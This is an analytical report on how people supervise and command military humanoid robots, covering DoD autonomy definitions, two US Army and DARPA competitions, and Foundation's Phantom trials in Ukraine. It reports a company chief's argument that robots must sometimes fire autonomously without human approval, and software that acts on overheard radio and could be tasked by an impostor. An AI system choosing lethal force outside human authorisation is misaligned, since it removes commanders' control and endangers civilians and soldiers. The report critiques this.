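# Human supervision and command of autonomous humanoid robots in military use

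## Military humanoid robots and the ways people supervise them

A humanoid robot has two legs, two arms and hands, so it can move around and use tools in places built for people. Armed forces in the United States, China and Ukraine are testing these robots for supply runs, scouting and, eventually, combat. The US Army wants prototypes of "militarized humanoids" that can work alongside soldiers (Hepburn, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*, 2025). Before an army sends an armed humanoid into a house, it will need to settle who steers or watches the robot, who may let it shoot, and who can keep it out of service. Most of the vocabulary for these roles comes from older debates about drones and missiles, and it fits a walking robot only roughly.

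By December 2026, the American and Ukrainian work had reached only the trial stage, as far as the public record shows. That September, Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, papers, patents and other records and found no armed humanoid in an active Chinese unit, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. Chinese state television showed a life-size military humanoid on 3 December, but Reuters could not immediately establish whether any operational unit had one, according to its report in The Straits Times, *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show*.

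### The case for a human shape, and the case against

The argument for giving robots legs and hands began with disasters. In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was running a contest around Atlas, a humanoid robot 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighing 330 pounds. Gill Pratt, who managed the programme, wanted to prove that a robot could open doors, climb stairs and use human tools "from screwdrivers to fire trucks" (Pellerin, *DARPA-Funded Robot Designed for Disaster Relief Tasks*, 2013). His example was the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Pratt said that venting the reactors in the first 24 hours would have prevented the explosions, but the people who set out to do it turned back when their dosimeters read too high. The small tracked robots of the time could go in and look around but could not do much about what they found.

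Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine who co-founded the robot maker Foundation Future Industries, points out that the American military builds its vehicles, tools and weapons for the human body. In CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* he predicts that humanoids will climb into Humvees, pick up M4 rifles and stand behind heavy machine guns, and says no other robotic form could use that whole arsenal. The company's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, also argues that an army using humanoids wouldn't have to redesign its equipment, according to Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* These are claims from men who are selling the robot, and LeBlanc himself says the most excitement so far has been about aircraft maintenance rather than combat.

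According to To Vima, Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told Reuters that humanoids could become useful inside buildings, tunnels and ships once their balance, sensing and endurance improve. She reasoned that a machine with both hands and legs can in theory move, climb and handle objects all at once. She thinks robots with wheels, tracks or four legs remain cheaper and more practical in large numbers for scouting or hauling supplies.

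Experience in Ukraine supports her last point. Parakilas (2026), of the research organisation RAND Europe, argues in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* that wheeled and tracked robots are simpler and cheaper than two-legged ones, present a lower profile, and may survive longer. He also worries about power. Newstream's *Humanoidní robot pro boj?* summarises his point that a robot has to recharge and a battlefield has no working sockets.

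Military robots can carry guns and handle objects without having legs. Noone's *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (2026) recounts how drone operators north of Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine, used three aircraft and two ground vehicles with large-calibre machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad, with no Ukrainian infantry taking part. RoboticsTomorrow's *Military Drills for Robots* (2019) describes RoMan, a tracked US Army research robot that used its arms and hands to drag heavy debris out of the way of vehicles.

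LeBlanc's argument about existing weapons looks weaker because a gun mount on a tracked vehicle does much of the same work for less money. The argument still holds for jobs that need hands in places tracked vehicles cannot reach, such as the top of a staircase. Even there, humanoids compete with four-legged robots. *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration*, a Global Times article, relays a state-television report that four-legged robots are better in tight spaces and at carrying weapons, while humanoids are suited to work in surroundings designed for people.

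### What the supervisor has to work with

A person supervising a humanoid remotely knows only what its sensors send back. Atlas had stereo cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The maker of the new Chinese robot says it has optical sensors and radar.

Software between the supervisor and the robot's limbs plans its movements. Atlas had 28 powered joints, and nobody can steer each one separately while also watching for an ambush. Pellerin reports that Pratt described two kinds of command in 2013. Bomb-disposal operators used motion-level commands, such as moving a centimetre forward or a centimetre to the left. With a task-level command, such as "open the door", the robot's own software has to recognise the door, work out the movements and check the result as it goes. DARPA deliberately degraded communications in its contest to make motion-level control impractical, so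 that teams would have to rely on task-level commands. A motion-tracking suit is another way to avoid controlling the joints individually. In the Chinese demonstration, a reporter wore such a device, and the robot beside her copied her squats, steps and arm movements in real time.

Remote supervision depends on the link between robot and operator. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Washington think tank CSIS calls this continuous connection the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share, because jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. According to Newstream, designers now tend to fit ground robots with both radio and fibre-optic cable, since an enemy can jam the radio and rough ground can damage the cable.

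The operator works from a control station. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, calls for weapons with autonomous functions to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The interface should make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

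The last component is the firing control, which is unusually hard to separate from other functions in a humanoid. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) divides a weapon system into at least four functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility), each of which can have its own degree of autonomy. Its example is the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun, whose motion detectors find targets automatically while its trigger is not autonomous. An engineer who mounts a gun on a vehicle can keep the firing circuit separate from the circuit that drives the wheels. A humanoid that picks up an ordinary rifle has no firing circuit, and the software that moves its trigger finger also turns door handles. Restoring the separation would require either a remote lock on the rifle or code that blocks the finger from pulling the trigger. This is an inference from the design,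 but it weakens the sales pitch that a humanoid can use the rifles an army already owns, because adding a remote lock would modify them.

### One room, four modes

Most of the standard terms for supervision come from the Department of Defense directive and classify weapons by who chooses the target. A White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive's 2023 text. The directive does not cover unarmed humanoids.

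In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot's movements from another location. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets its operator end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

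Academics more often talk about a human "in the loop", who must approve each use of force, or "on the loop", who watches and can stop the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the first with semi-autonomous weapons and the second with operator-supervised ones.

Suppose soldiers believe that armed men are holding an upstairs room, and their commander sends a humanoid with a rifle in ahead of them.

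| Mode | Who decides how it moves | Who identifies the target | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The operator, movement by movement | The operator, from the camera feed | The operator |
| Semi-autonomous | The operator orders it into the room; software plans the steps | Software may point out armed people; the operator selects one | The operator, by selecting the target; software may time the shot |
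| Operator-supervised autonomous | Software, within the mission | Software | Software, unless the operator halts it |
| Autonomous | Software, within the mission | Software | Software, after a person has activated it |

In teleoperation, one person makes all three decisions and has to divide their attention among them. The operator must steer the robot through the doorway while judging the people on the other side, using a camera and a link that may drop.

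Under the Department of Defense definition, a semi-autonomous robot's software may track people, rank the selected targets and even choose when to fire, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. For example, an operator might select a man with a rifle behind a table, and the robot waits for a clear line of fire. Two seconds later, the man drops the rifle and raises his hands. Humanitarian law protects people who are surrendering, but To Vima reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons may fail to recognise surrender reliably because it depends so much on context. If the robot fires anyway, it has still engaged only the target that a person selected. A human in the loop in the strict sense, who approves each use of force, would have to check the target again just before the shot. This conclusion is an inference,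 but it follows fairly directly from the definition's wording.

Groups raise a similar difficulty. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a general type of target does not. The three men a drone has just filmed entering the house might therefore qualify, while "anyone in there with a gun" sounds like a type. Just Security asks whether the original selection still covers a search for individual tanks if the formation scatters before the weapons arrive. The same question applies to men in a house, who can scatter into other rooms in seconds.

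Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation's statement to a United Nations expert group that an operator who presses the button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike exercises little judgment. The delegation concluded that control over every step and judgment over the use of force do not always go together.

The person supervising an operator-supervised robot can only veto its actions, and doing so takes time. In a room four metres across, the software could detect, aim and fire before the operator has made sense of the picture. This supervision may work well enough for a weapon that guards a perimeter and gives its operator half a minute, but it could easily be nominal for room entry.

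At the highest level of autonomy, the last human decision is to activate the weapon. The nearest precedents are flying weapons. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainian intelligence has described Russia's V2U munition as autonomous. But CSIS holds that nobody has yet fielded full end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest. Neither weapon is much of a guide to how a humanoid would perform indoors, because a frightened civilian and a gunman can look alike in a dark room, whereas a radar can be detected by its transmissions.

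A robot's place on this ladder also depends on how its users run it. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can reportedly fly a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that such a weapon has the capacity for autonomy but is semi-autonomous in practice. Users could presumably switch a humanoid between modes in the same way, by changing its settings without visibly altering the machine.

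### Walking is not shooting

Teleoperation refers to who steers the robot, while the other three modes in the table differ in who selects the target and who can start or stop the shooting, regardless of how the robot moves. A robot could climb the stairs, avoid the furniture and take up a position by the door on its own, but fire only when a person commands it to. The SGR-1, by contrast, is stationary but finds its own targets.

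Public claims about "autonomous" humanoids often don't distinguish between moving without human control and deciding to shoot without it. Global Times reports that a spokesman for China North Industries Group, which made the robot shown at the Chinese air show in December, said there that it could navigate and patrol autonomously, while the military commentator Song Zhongping judged from the video that it still needed a person to steer it around obstacles. They disagree about the robot's walking, which leaves open who would decide to shoot if it carried a gun.

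A jammed link is a good reason to let a robot find its own way, as DARPA assumed in its contest, and people also cite it as a reason to let weapons choose their own targets. But a robot that loses its signal and walks back down the stairs risks a fall, while one that keeps shooting risks killing somebody whom no person has looked at. An army can accept the first risk without accepting the second, and a shutdown plan has to treat them separately.

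### Operator, commander and safety official

"A human is in control" can refer to several people. CSIS counts three to six people for a typical strike by a single small drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage.

The operator of the humanoid at the door steers it or gives it tasks and, in the semi-autonomous mode, selects the target. The commander who ordered it into the house is responsible for that decision and can set limits, for instance that the robot may look but not fire until someone has accounted for the family that lives there. The Department of Defense directive distinguishes between those who authorise a weapon's use, those who direct it and those who operate it, and requires all of them to follow the law of war.

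The test or safety official is far from the house and finished work months earlier. In the American system, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether the weapons under that office's oversight have passed realistic trials, and must approve the plans for operational and live-fire tests of the largest programmes. A panel of three officials senior to the Director can refuse certain autonomous weapons outright. Commanders in the field must then use a weapon in keeping with how it was designed, tested and approved.

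A commander who urgently needs a room cleared cannot make an untested robot fit for the task by ordering it in. If the trials covered only guard duty in a warehouse, having an experienced operator ready to stop the robot does not make up for the missing tests. The operator can halt one robot during one operation but cannot know how its software will behave in a situation that nobody has tested. The safety official can keep the robot out of the building but has no authority over whom it may shoot inside.

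## Two US military competitions for humanoid robots

The American military has run two public competitions for humanoid robots. DARPA's Robotics Challenge, which ended in Pomona, California, in June 2015, focused on disaster relief. The Army's xTechHumanoid competition ended at a Marine Corps base in Virginia in September 2026, and its organisers wanted robots that could work beside soldiers. In both, people had to direct robots over real ground in front of an audience, so the results provide some evidence about supervision as well as walking.

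### The DARPA finals of 2015

Twenty-three robots competed in Pomona for a first prize of $2 million, according to WUWM's *At DARPA Challenge, Robots (Slowly) Move Toward Better Disaster Recovery* (2015). Each had an hour to score up to eight points on tasks that included driving a car, opening a door, pulling a lever and climbing stairs. The robots ran untethered, so nothing caught them if they lost their balance. A DARPA representative had predicted that most or all of them would fall. Robots fell backwards on the stairs and sideways on the rubble, and several fell on their faces after opening a door.

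DARPA degraded the teams' communications to push them towards task-level commands, but people still had a very large role. WUWM reported that every team's operators were in a separate garage, clustered around big screens and pushing buttons to trigger every move. One button can set off a long sequence planned by the robot's software, so the operators were not necessarily steering joint by joint, but the robots were not choosing what to do next.

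Steve McGill operated the robot for Team THOR, a group with students from UCLA and the University of Pennsylvania. He could see only what the robot's sensors picked up. The robot took more than 40 minutes to drive down the track, open the door and turn a valve. Then it fell over, and the camera feed swung from the ground to the sky. The team was happy with its three points because most teams scored three or fewer.

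Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, a 440-pound robot that has arms and hands and rolls on tracks, fell in the doorway. Other teams had to send people out to lift their fallen robots, but CHIMP got up without anyone touching it. This took more than five minutes, and CHIMP still finished every task within the hour. Team leader Tony Stentz praised "the crew back in the garage", so the robot probably had their help in getting up. The recovery earned no points, although getting up after a fall may be the most useful thing a robot can do where nobody can reach it.

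The $2 million went to a South Korean team whose robot, DRC-HUBO, finished all eight tasks in less than 45 minutes, according to Scientific American's *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge*. The humanoid could also kneel and roll on wheels, which was faster and more stable than walking. Two of the robots that completed the course could therefore move without walking.

A robot on wheels or tracks can sit still while its operator waits for the next picture, which helps a great deal when the link is poor. A robot standing on two legs has to keep balancing, so its software must handle balance whether or not anyone is connected. This also complicates an emergency stop. The finals suggested that a person could get a humanoid through a door and up a staircase from a distance, but slowly, and with several colleagues helping. Soldiers waiting outside a house usually can't spend minutes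 discussing whether the robot should turn a little more, as a contest team can.

Nobody repeated the exercise for a long time. The US standards agency NIST designed the challenge's tests, and its *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark* describes the challenge as the last rigorous comparison of humanoid robots' performance. NIST now proposes a new benchmark for the minimum physical abilities to expect of a humanoid. Without such a benchmark, an army that wants to know what the market can supply has to rely largely on manufacturers' figures or hold a competition.

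### What the Army asked for

The Army opened a competition called xTechHumanoid to entries in August 2025, together with the Humanoid Community of Collaboration, a body that has worked on humanoids across the armed services since December 2023. Companies could enter a whole robot, which the Army called a baseline system, or an advanced subsystem such as a power supply, sensor or software. They submitted a five-page white paper and an optional short video.

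The Army received 103 submissions and picked ten finalists, each of which got $25,000. Hepburn's launch notice offered $75,000 each to up to two whole-robot winners and $30,000 each to up to three subsystem winners. These prizes and the finalists' payments add up to the advertised $490,000. Winners could also compete for follow-on contracts from a pool of up to $1.25 million. These sums are very small for a weapons programme. The Czech news site Centrum.cz reports in *Armáda USA vybrala humanoida Alex pro místa, kde vojákům hrozí smrt* that a follow-on contract would pay for a prototype for further trials, and that the Army has not announced a series purchase or a plan to put the winning robot into service.

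The missions were very ambitious for such a small budget. According to the 2025 announcement, as reported by Military Times, robots would be tested on group tasks "in the context of a military small unit mission conducted in a combat situation". The baseline capabilities included guarding a checkpoint, crossing gaps, clearing obstacles and fighting fires.

*Omnia*, one entrant's white paper (Habib and Petruzzelli, 2025), proposes a method for training humanoids on simulated data and matches it to the Army's numbered expectations, HAW 001 to 014 (HAW stands for "Humanoid Augmented Warfare"). The items it cites cover mobility, perception, endurance, avoiding detection, and "AI-enabled autonomy and mission command". Habib and Petruzzelli interpret the last item to mean that a humanoid should plan and adapt by itself as well as follow orders. This is a seller's reading, but it suggests that the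 Army was asking for less supervision from the start.

Robert Griffin, a senior researcher at IHMC Robotics, told Military Times that each individual requirement was "beyond what is possible given the current state of the art". For example, he said no robot in the world can run at 28 miles an hour while carrying 50 pounds and operating for 24 hours. By comparison, Centrum.cz lists the maker's figures for his own robot, Alex, as a walking speed of just over 1.5 metres per second (about 3.4 miles an hour), a load of just over 15 kilograms (33 pounds) and a battery life of "2+ hrs", with no indication of what the robot was doing during that time.

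Griffin's example combines three demands, so it doesn't quite prove that each one is out of reach separately. He also had an interest in lowering expectations. But a contest in Beijing gives him some independent support. eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026) reports that nine of 12 humanoid teams failed to complete a simulated firefighting mission there in August 2026. Firefighting was on the Army's list as a baseline task.

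### Alex at Quantico

Nine of the ten finalists showed their work at Marine Corps Base Quantico on 9 and 10 September 2026. The planned timetable in NCMS's *Joint Summit Robotics in Sustainment 9* gave IHMC 40 minutes to demonstrate its robot and 30 minutes to pitch it and answer questions.

Because no team could meet every requirement, each had to choose what to work on. Griffin's team wanted Alex to turn up, move around unsupported at a reasonable pace and respond to commands. In the video that Military Times describes, Alex follows voice commands to walk through a field. A person then steers it by remote control through woods and across gravel. Alex grasps a small shovel and starts to dig, but fails to tip the dirt into a bucket. Finally it collapses and is taken off the site on a gurney.

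One bad ending is weak evidence of how often Alex falls. Four months earlier, according to Centrum.cz, the robot had walked over gravel, slippery surfaces and uneven pavements for the Office of Naval Research in Maryland, without external power or a safety line. Still, the need for a gurney shows that a practical problem had remained since Pomona. Alex weighs 85 kilograms, so if it collapses in a street under fire, soldiers must either abandon it or retrieve it and expose themselves to the danger they sent it to face.

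The change from voice to remote control matters more for supervision. Military Times gives no reason for it, and the team may have wanted to show both. But if Alex needed remote control because the ground was harder, it depended most on its link to the operator in the sort of terrain where links are least reliable, and an army would want it to depend on the link least there.

Another finalist, the Massachusetts company Aptima, was working on this problem by developing software to help a humanoid recover when it slips or catches a foot. Jordan Coker, a research engineer at Aptima, said in *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima’s Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026) that there would be "no human telling it how to move". Most walking robots rely on a library of preset gaits, which tend to fail when the terrain changes unexpectedly or the sensors miss something. Aptima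 instead runs thousands of simulations at once and rewards the software for movements that work, so a simulated robot can go through months of slips and snags in about a day. Coker put the system at level three or four on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning that it was still experimental. The software would handle only the robot's footing, which would give the supervisor one less thing to control over a bad link.

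Aptima did not win. The Army named five winners on 11 September, according to Kent's *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech*, written for the Army office that runs xTech. Military Times cites an announcement dated 29 September.

| Winner | Entry |
|---|---|
| IHMC Robotics | Alex, a complete humanoid with ballistic protection, under a mix of AI and human control |
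| ACES Group | Energy storage, from large installations down to a single robot's battery |
| Hydroplane | A compact hydrogen fuel cell |
| Ras Labs | Fingertip sensors that detect force, shape and slipping |
| Velocity Explorations | Software that turns information and a commander's intent into robot actions |

Only one of the five winning entries is a robot. The other four are subsystems, though the launch notice had allowed for only three, and Kent doesn't explain the change or give the size of each prize. According to Military Times, the Army tested whether Hydroplane's fuel cell could power a humanoid, but it never powered one at the event. The judges seem to have concluded that the subsystems are further along than complete robots. The Humanoid Community of Collaboration plans to work on power and energy next, among other areas.

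### Orders overheard on the radio

Of the five winning entries, Velocity's raises the hardest question about who is in charge. As Military Times describes it, the software lets a robot listen to radio traffic between people, work out their movements and tasks, build a picture of the wider battlefield and then determine how to act. The robot could therefore act without anyone having spoken to it. In Kent's account, the software translates "trusted information and command intent" into separate actions for a humanoid, so somebody has already decided what the robot should achieve.

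The idea is fairly old. In *The Combat Causal Reasoner Approach*, Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2010) built on an earlier project in which an unmanned vehicle tracked the members of a small unit and moved to complement their movements. Their software was meant to recognise the soldiers' goals and choose a suitable action, and they demonstrated it on a ground robot. Unlike the earlier project, which relied on soldiers' movements, Velocity's software uses what they say over the radio.

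Soldiers under fire have no time to brief a robot, and a squad works partly because its members notice what the others are doing and adjust. A robot would therefore be useful if it could hear that a team is running low on ammunition and bring some over without being told.

But a squad leader might radio a corporal to open a door and check the back room when the robot happens to be standing nearest to the door. A private who overheard this would know that the job was the corporal's. If the robot opened the door, the squad leader could truthfully say that she never ordered it to. Radio traffic is also full of guesses, corrections and plans that people soon drop, and the software would have to tell these apart from decisions. An enemy who got onto the channel with a convincing voice might be able to give the robot a task without hacking it. Griffin himself said that people can easily confuse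 or manipulate current AI models. The word "trusted" in Kent's account suggests some kind of filter on sources, but she doesn't describe one.

Australian researchers offer a partial answer in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). They propose designing the interaction between soldiers and robots around mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Under that model, a robot could reasonably infer the steps of a task from what it hears, provided that the aim came from someone entitled to set it. They also note that decision makers with different priorities could reach very different outcomes from the same information. Two sergeants listening to the same channel might want the robot in different places, and improving the robot's ability to understand speech would not settle whose order it should follow.

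One plausible arrangement, which neither Velocity nor the Army has described, is for the robot to act on overheard talk only for harmless jobs such as fetching supplies or getting out of the way. Before doing anything that could hurt someone, it would announce the task it had inferred and wait for a designated person to confirm it. This would take a few seconds and some radio time, but an identifiable person would have given the order.

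### What the judges scored

Officials judged the white papers on criteria that included military utility, technical merit and technological maturity, according to Military Times. Hepburn writes that the live event was meant to validate the technology's readiness, refine its performance and make sure that it met the Army's needs. Neither her launch notice nor Kent's account of the results mentions scoring how well an operator could supervise a robot, how quickly anyone could stop it, or what it did after losing its signal. Autonomy is listed among the advanced subsystems, so a company could win by reducing the supervisor's work but had no obvious reason to make the supervisor more effective.

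The judges may have assessed these things anyway. The numbered list paired autonomy with mission command, and that item could easily have included a test of whether a robot obeys changed orders. The organisers presumably also wanted a way to stop an 85-kilogram machine near spectators, though such a precaution need not have been scored. On the public record, Alex's win is evidence that the robot could walk outdoors and respond to commands on the day. The win is almost no evidence of whether a soldier could keep control of it over a failing link, and a prize contest does not replace formal acceptance testing.

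Adding such tests would not have been expensive. DARPA had already included a bad communications link in its course. At Quantico, the judges could have cut Alex's signal halfway through the woods, or had two people give Velocity's software contradictory instructions over the radio. Griffin told Military Times that nobody with "a modicum of ethics" would say that robots need to make life-or-death decisions.

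## The Phantom robot in US trials and in Ukraine

Sankaet Pathak, the chief executive of Foundation Future Industries, thinks robots will sometimes need to make those decisions. His San Francisco company builds a humanoid, the Phantom MK-1, and hopes to arm its successors. In February 2026 the company sent two of the robots to Ukraine and described this as the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre. Nearly all public information about the trial comes from Pathak and his co-founder Mike LeBlanc, and published accounts differ on whether the trial involved weapons.

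### What the MK-1 can do

The MK-1 stands 5 feet 9 inches tall, weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms) and walks at 1.7 metres per second, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son*. It has five-fingered hands and eight cameras. Reports of its payload vary. The Next Web and Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine*, which relays Pathak's CNBC interview, both give 44 pounds (20 kilograms). 24 Канал's *США планують масово виробляти гуманоїдних роботів, які підуть попереду солдатів* cites a Euronews figure of 25 to 30 kilograms. Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, a Wall Street Journal article from September 2026, gives 40 kilograms. Pathak told CNBC that the next model would carry double, so the Journal may have reported the new model's payload as the MK-1's.

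The MK-1 isn't waterproof, and Ukrinform reports that its battery life is too short for use at scale. A BBC reporter who visited the company found a robot with no battery. According to the BBC's June 2026 report, republished by Hiru News, the robot also can't get up after a fall, and its hands are weak and lack proper wrists. In February, a TIME reporter watched a Phantom crash to the floor more than once, according to *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), The Independent (Uganda)'s reprint of the TIME story.

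Foundation gives a more favorable account of its factory work. According to The Next Web (2026), it claims that MK-1s worked on the production of over 24,000 cars in 2025 and that customers now use the robots every weekday. Both accounts could be accurate, because a car plant has flat floors, a roof and ready access to power. Pathak promises that the MK-2 will keep out dust and water, recover from falls and run for about six hours. TIME expected the robot in April 2026, but in September the Journal still described it as in development.

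An AI system called Cortex directs the robot. A person gives the robot a goal within a task it has trained for, such as moving supplies or mapping the inside of a building. One model, trained on examples of the task, interprets the goal and draws up a plan. A second model, trained on internet videos and the robot's own experience, predicts how the surroundings will respond to each movement. The BBC's reporter saw the Phantom playing with children's blocks, one way the company was collecting that experience.

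People can also steer the robot. The Next Web describes a blend of independent operation and supervised teleoperation, and in *Humanoid Robots Headed to War?*, Orrall controlled an MK-1 with a virtual-reality headset. It is not clear from any account of the Ukraine trial how much of the work the robots did under direct control and how much by themselves, so it is hard to learn anything from the trial about supervision.

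### Two robots, several accounts

Just before the shipment, eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* reported that the two robots would support reconnaissance and carry no weapons. Five months later, Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, drawing on Euronews, reported that they had been through logistics trials and that armed tests were still to come. Between the two reports, Pathak gave the BBC a different account.

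| When in 2026 | Account | What the robots were doing in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| February | eWeek | Reconnaissance, without weapons (the plan) |
| February to March | The Independent (Uganda), from TIME | Frontline reconnaissance support, "initially" |
| May | Ukrinform, from CNBC | Picking up supplies in hazardous areas |
| June | Hiru News, from the BBC | Tests by the Ukrainian military that include weaponisation |
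| July | Politis, from Euronews | Logistics; Pathak expects weapons tests "as early as next year" |
| August | 24 Канал | Entering unchecked buildings, mapping them, carrying equipment |
| September | Hindustan Times, from the Wall Street Journal | Moving objects around |

Most of these accounts are compatible, since the same robot can scout buildings and carry boxes. The June and July accounts conflict unless Pathak meant different things by "weaponisation", because the June account describes it as already part of the testing and the July account has the company beginning it the following year. A possible explanation is that someone selling a military robot might well describe inspecting and transporting weapons as weaponisation, and Semafor reported in April that the robots in the Ukrainian tests could do both. The Next Web stated in the spring that no humanoid had ever fired a weapon in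 a conflict, and none of the later accounts describes a Phantom doing so.

The published accounts do not make clear who supervised the trial. Ukrinform reports that the US government backed the tests and that Ukrainian officials took part, while the BBC reports that the Ukrainian military tested the robot. None of the accounts names a unit, officer or operator. LeBlanc took the robot to Ukraine himself, so the company presumably played a large part in running the trial as well as describing it.

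Foundation's record makes its own claims harder to trust. In 2024 CNBC reported that the company had exaggerated its ties to General Motors while raising money, including a supposed $300 million purchase order. General Motors denied all of it, and LeBlanc confirmed the denial and said he was "embarrassed" by the marketing materials. A short report from the Ukrainian officials on what the robots did, how often they fell and who was steering them would be more useful than another interview with Pathak.

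Ukraine can compare the Phantom with the ground robots it already uses. These took part in more than 7,000 operations in January 2026 alone, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026). Most of these operations were deliveries of ammunition, food and other supplies. The robots also evacuate wounded soldiers, and some fight with remotely controlled guns. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, says in RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’* that the ground robots regularly save lives but would probably struggle to hold territory.

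Compared with that number, two humanoids picking up supplies add almost nothing. LeBlanc suggests that a Phantom might do better than wheeled or tracked robots in low bunkers, and in The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS points to stairwells, ladders and basements. A trial designed to settle the question would send a Phantom and a tracked robot into the same basement.

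### What the $24 million pays for

Foundation holds research contracts worth a combined $24 million with the US Army, Navy and Air Force. According to Ukrinform, the contracts cover feasibility testing in inspection, logistics and weapons handling. Pathak told the BBC that the US pilot program is limited to handling weapons and doesn't include firing them.

24 Канал notes that Foundation's contracts pay for trials and not for a fleet of combat robots, although Tangermann (2026), in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, describes a Pentagon contract to build humanoids that go to war in place of people. Foundation inherited some of the contracts when it bought another company, Boardwalk, including an Air Force award of about $1.8 million, so the total partly reflects earlier decisions to fund that company's work. One contract is a Phase 3 award under SBIR, a federal programme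 for small companies' research. TIME reports that this effectively makes Foundation an approved military vendor. That status lets the company sell to the armed forces, but it doesn't certify that a Phantom is safe to arm.

The difference between handling weapons and firing them is also smaller than it sounds. A Phantom held a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16 rifle for TIME's photographer and reporter. The company was due to start tests with the Marine Corps "methods of entry" course, where the robot would learn to place explosives on doors so that troops could breach them more safely. It could do that without firing anything, and a Marine could keep the detonator, but the robot would still have carried a live charge to a house with people inside. Somebody would need to decide what happens if it falls over on the way. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover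 unarmed humanoids, so it may not apply to a robot that is only learning to hold a rifle.

### A mortar near Las Vegas and a robot with armour

A humanoid reportedly fired a mortar near Las Vegas in June 2026. This would be an exception to the no-firing limit if Foundation was responsible, but the evidence that it was is thin. 24 Канал writes that the company's website carries demonstrations with mortar equipment, which makes Foundation the most likely maker, but the outlet does not place these demonstrations in Nevada or describe a live shot. In July, Federal Times' *Could humanoid robots be used to fire mortars?* (2026) introduced a video in which an "emerging robotics company" discussed how humanoids "could one day" breach doors and fire certain weapons. That wording would be odd if the company had fired a mortar with a humanoid the month before. The firing remains unconfirmed, and neither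 source identifies who aimed the mortar or gave the order to fire.

With a mortar, there may be no distinction between handling the weapon and firing it. A soldier fires a typical infantry mortar by dropping the bomb down the tube, so a robot that only loads the weapon also fires it, though the people who aimed the tube would still have chosen the target. A company could therefore accurately describe the same demonstration as moving ammunition or as a robot firing a weapon.

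The other robot, Alex, is easier to identify. The Florida research institute IHMC entered it in the Army's competition, and TechSpot covered it in September in *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026). Neither that article nor Kent's for the Army mentions a weapon, and the armour is meant to protect the robot.

IHMC's own plans for Alex are peaceful. The Office of Naval Research funds the project, according to Rick's Blog, and Local Pulse (2025) describes the robot as a stand-in for first responders in disasters. But IHMC and Foundation have overlapping histories, so their robots are easy to confuse. Curry (2026), in *Meet ‘Alex’*, names Boardwalk Robotics as IHMC's commercial partner on Alex. The BBC reports that Foundation bought one of the institute's spin-outs for part of its core technology. That spin-out is almost certainly Boardwalk.

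### A promise with exceptions

Foundation has said several times that a human will authorise lethal decisions, but the promise has weakened. In November 2025 the company said that Phantoms would not be autonomous and that their operators would make the final decision to fire, according to Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025). A few months later, TIME reported that human approval was the company's "intention".

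In May, Pathak told CNBC that some armed uses would keep a human confirmation step, but that the robots would have to make fully autonomous decisions in certain time-critical situations. In June, he told the BBC that a person should approve any use of lethal force, but made an exception for cases where firing autonomously might be needed to avoid a catastrophic outcome. He also saw scenarios in which human authorisation was, in the BBC's paraphrase, "less critical".

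These exceptions could easily apply so often that the rule has little effect. Entering a room with an armed man in it is time-critical almost by definition, and a soldier being shot would probably count as a catastrophic outcome. Pathak hasn't publicly said who would decide that an exception applies. If the robot's software decides, it takes over the human's job before anyone fires.

No public description of the contracts mentions a clause that holds Foundation to its promise, though a pilot that excludes firing would hardly need one. TIME and The Next Web overstate Pentagon policy when they suggest that it requires a person's approval even without such a clause. Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but also sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. The directive binds the department, and a company's assurances to journalists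 add nothing to its requirements.

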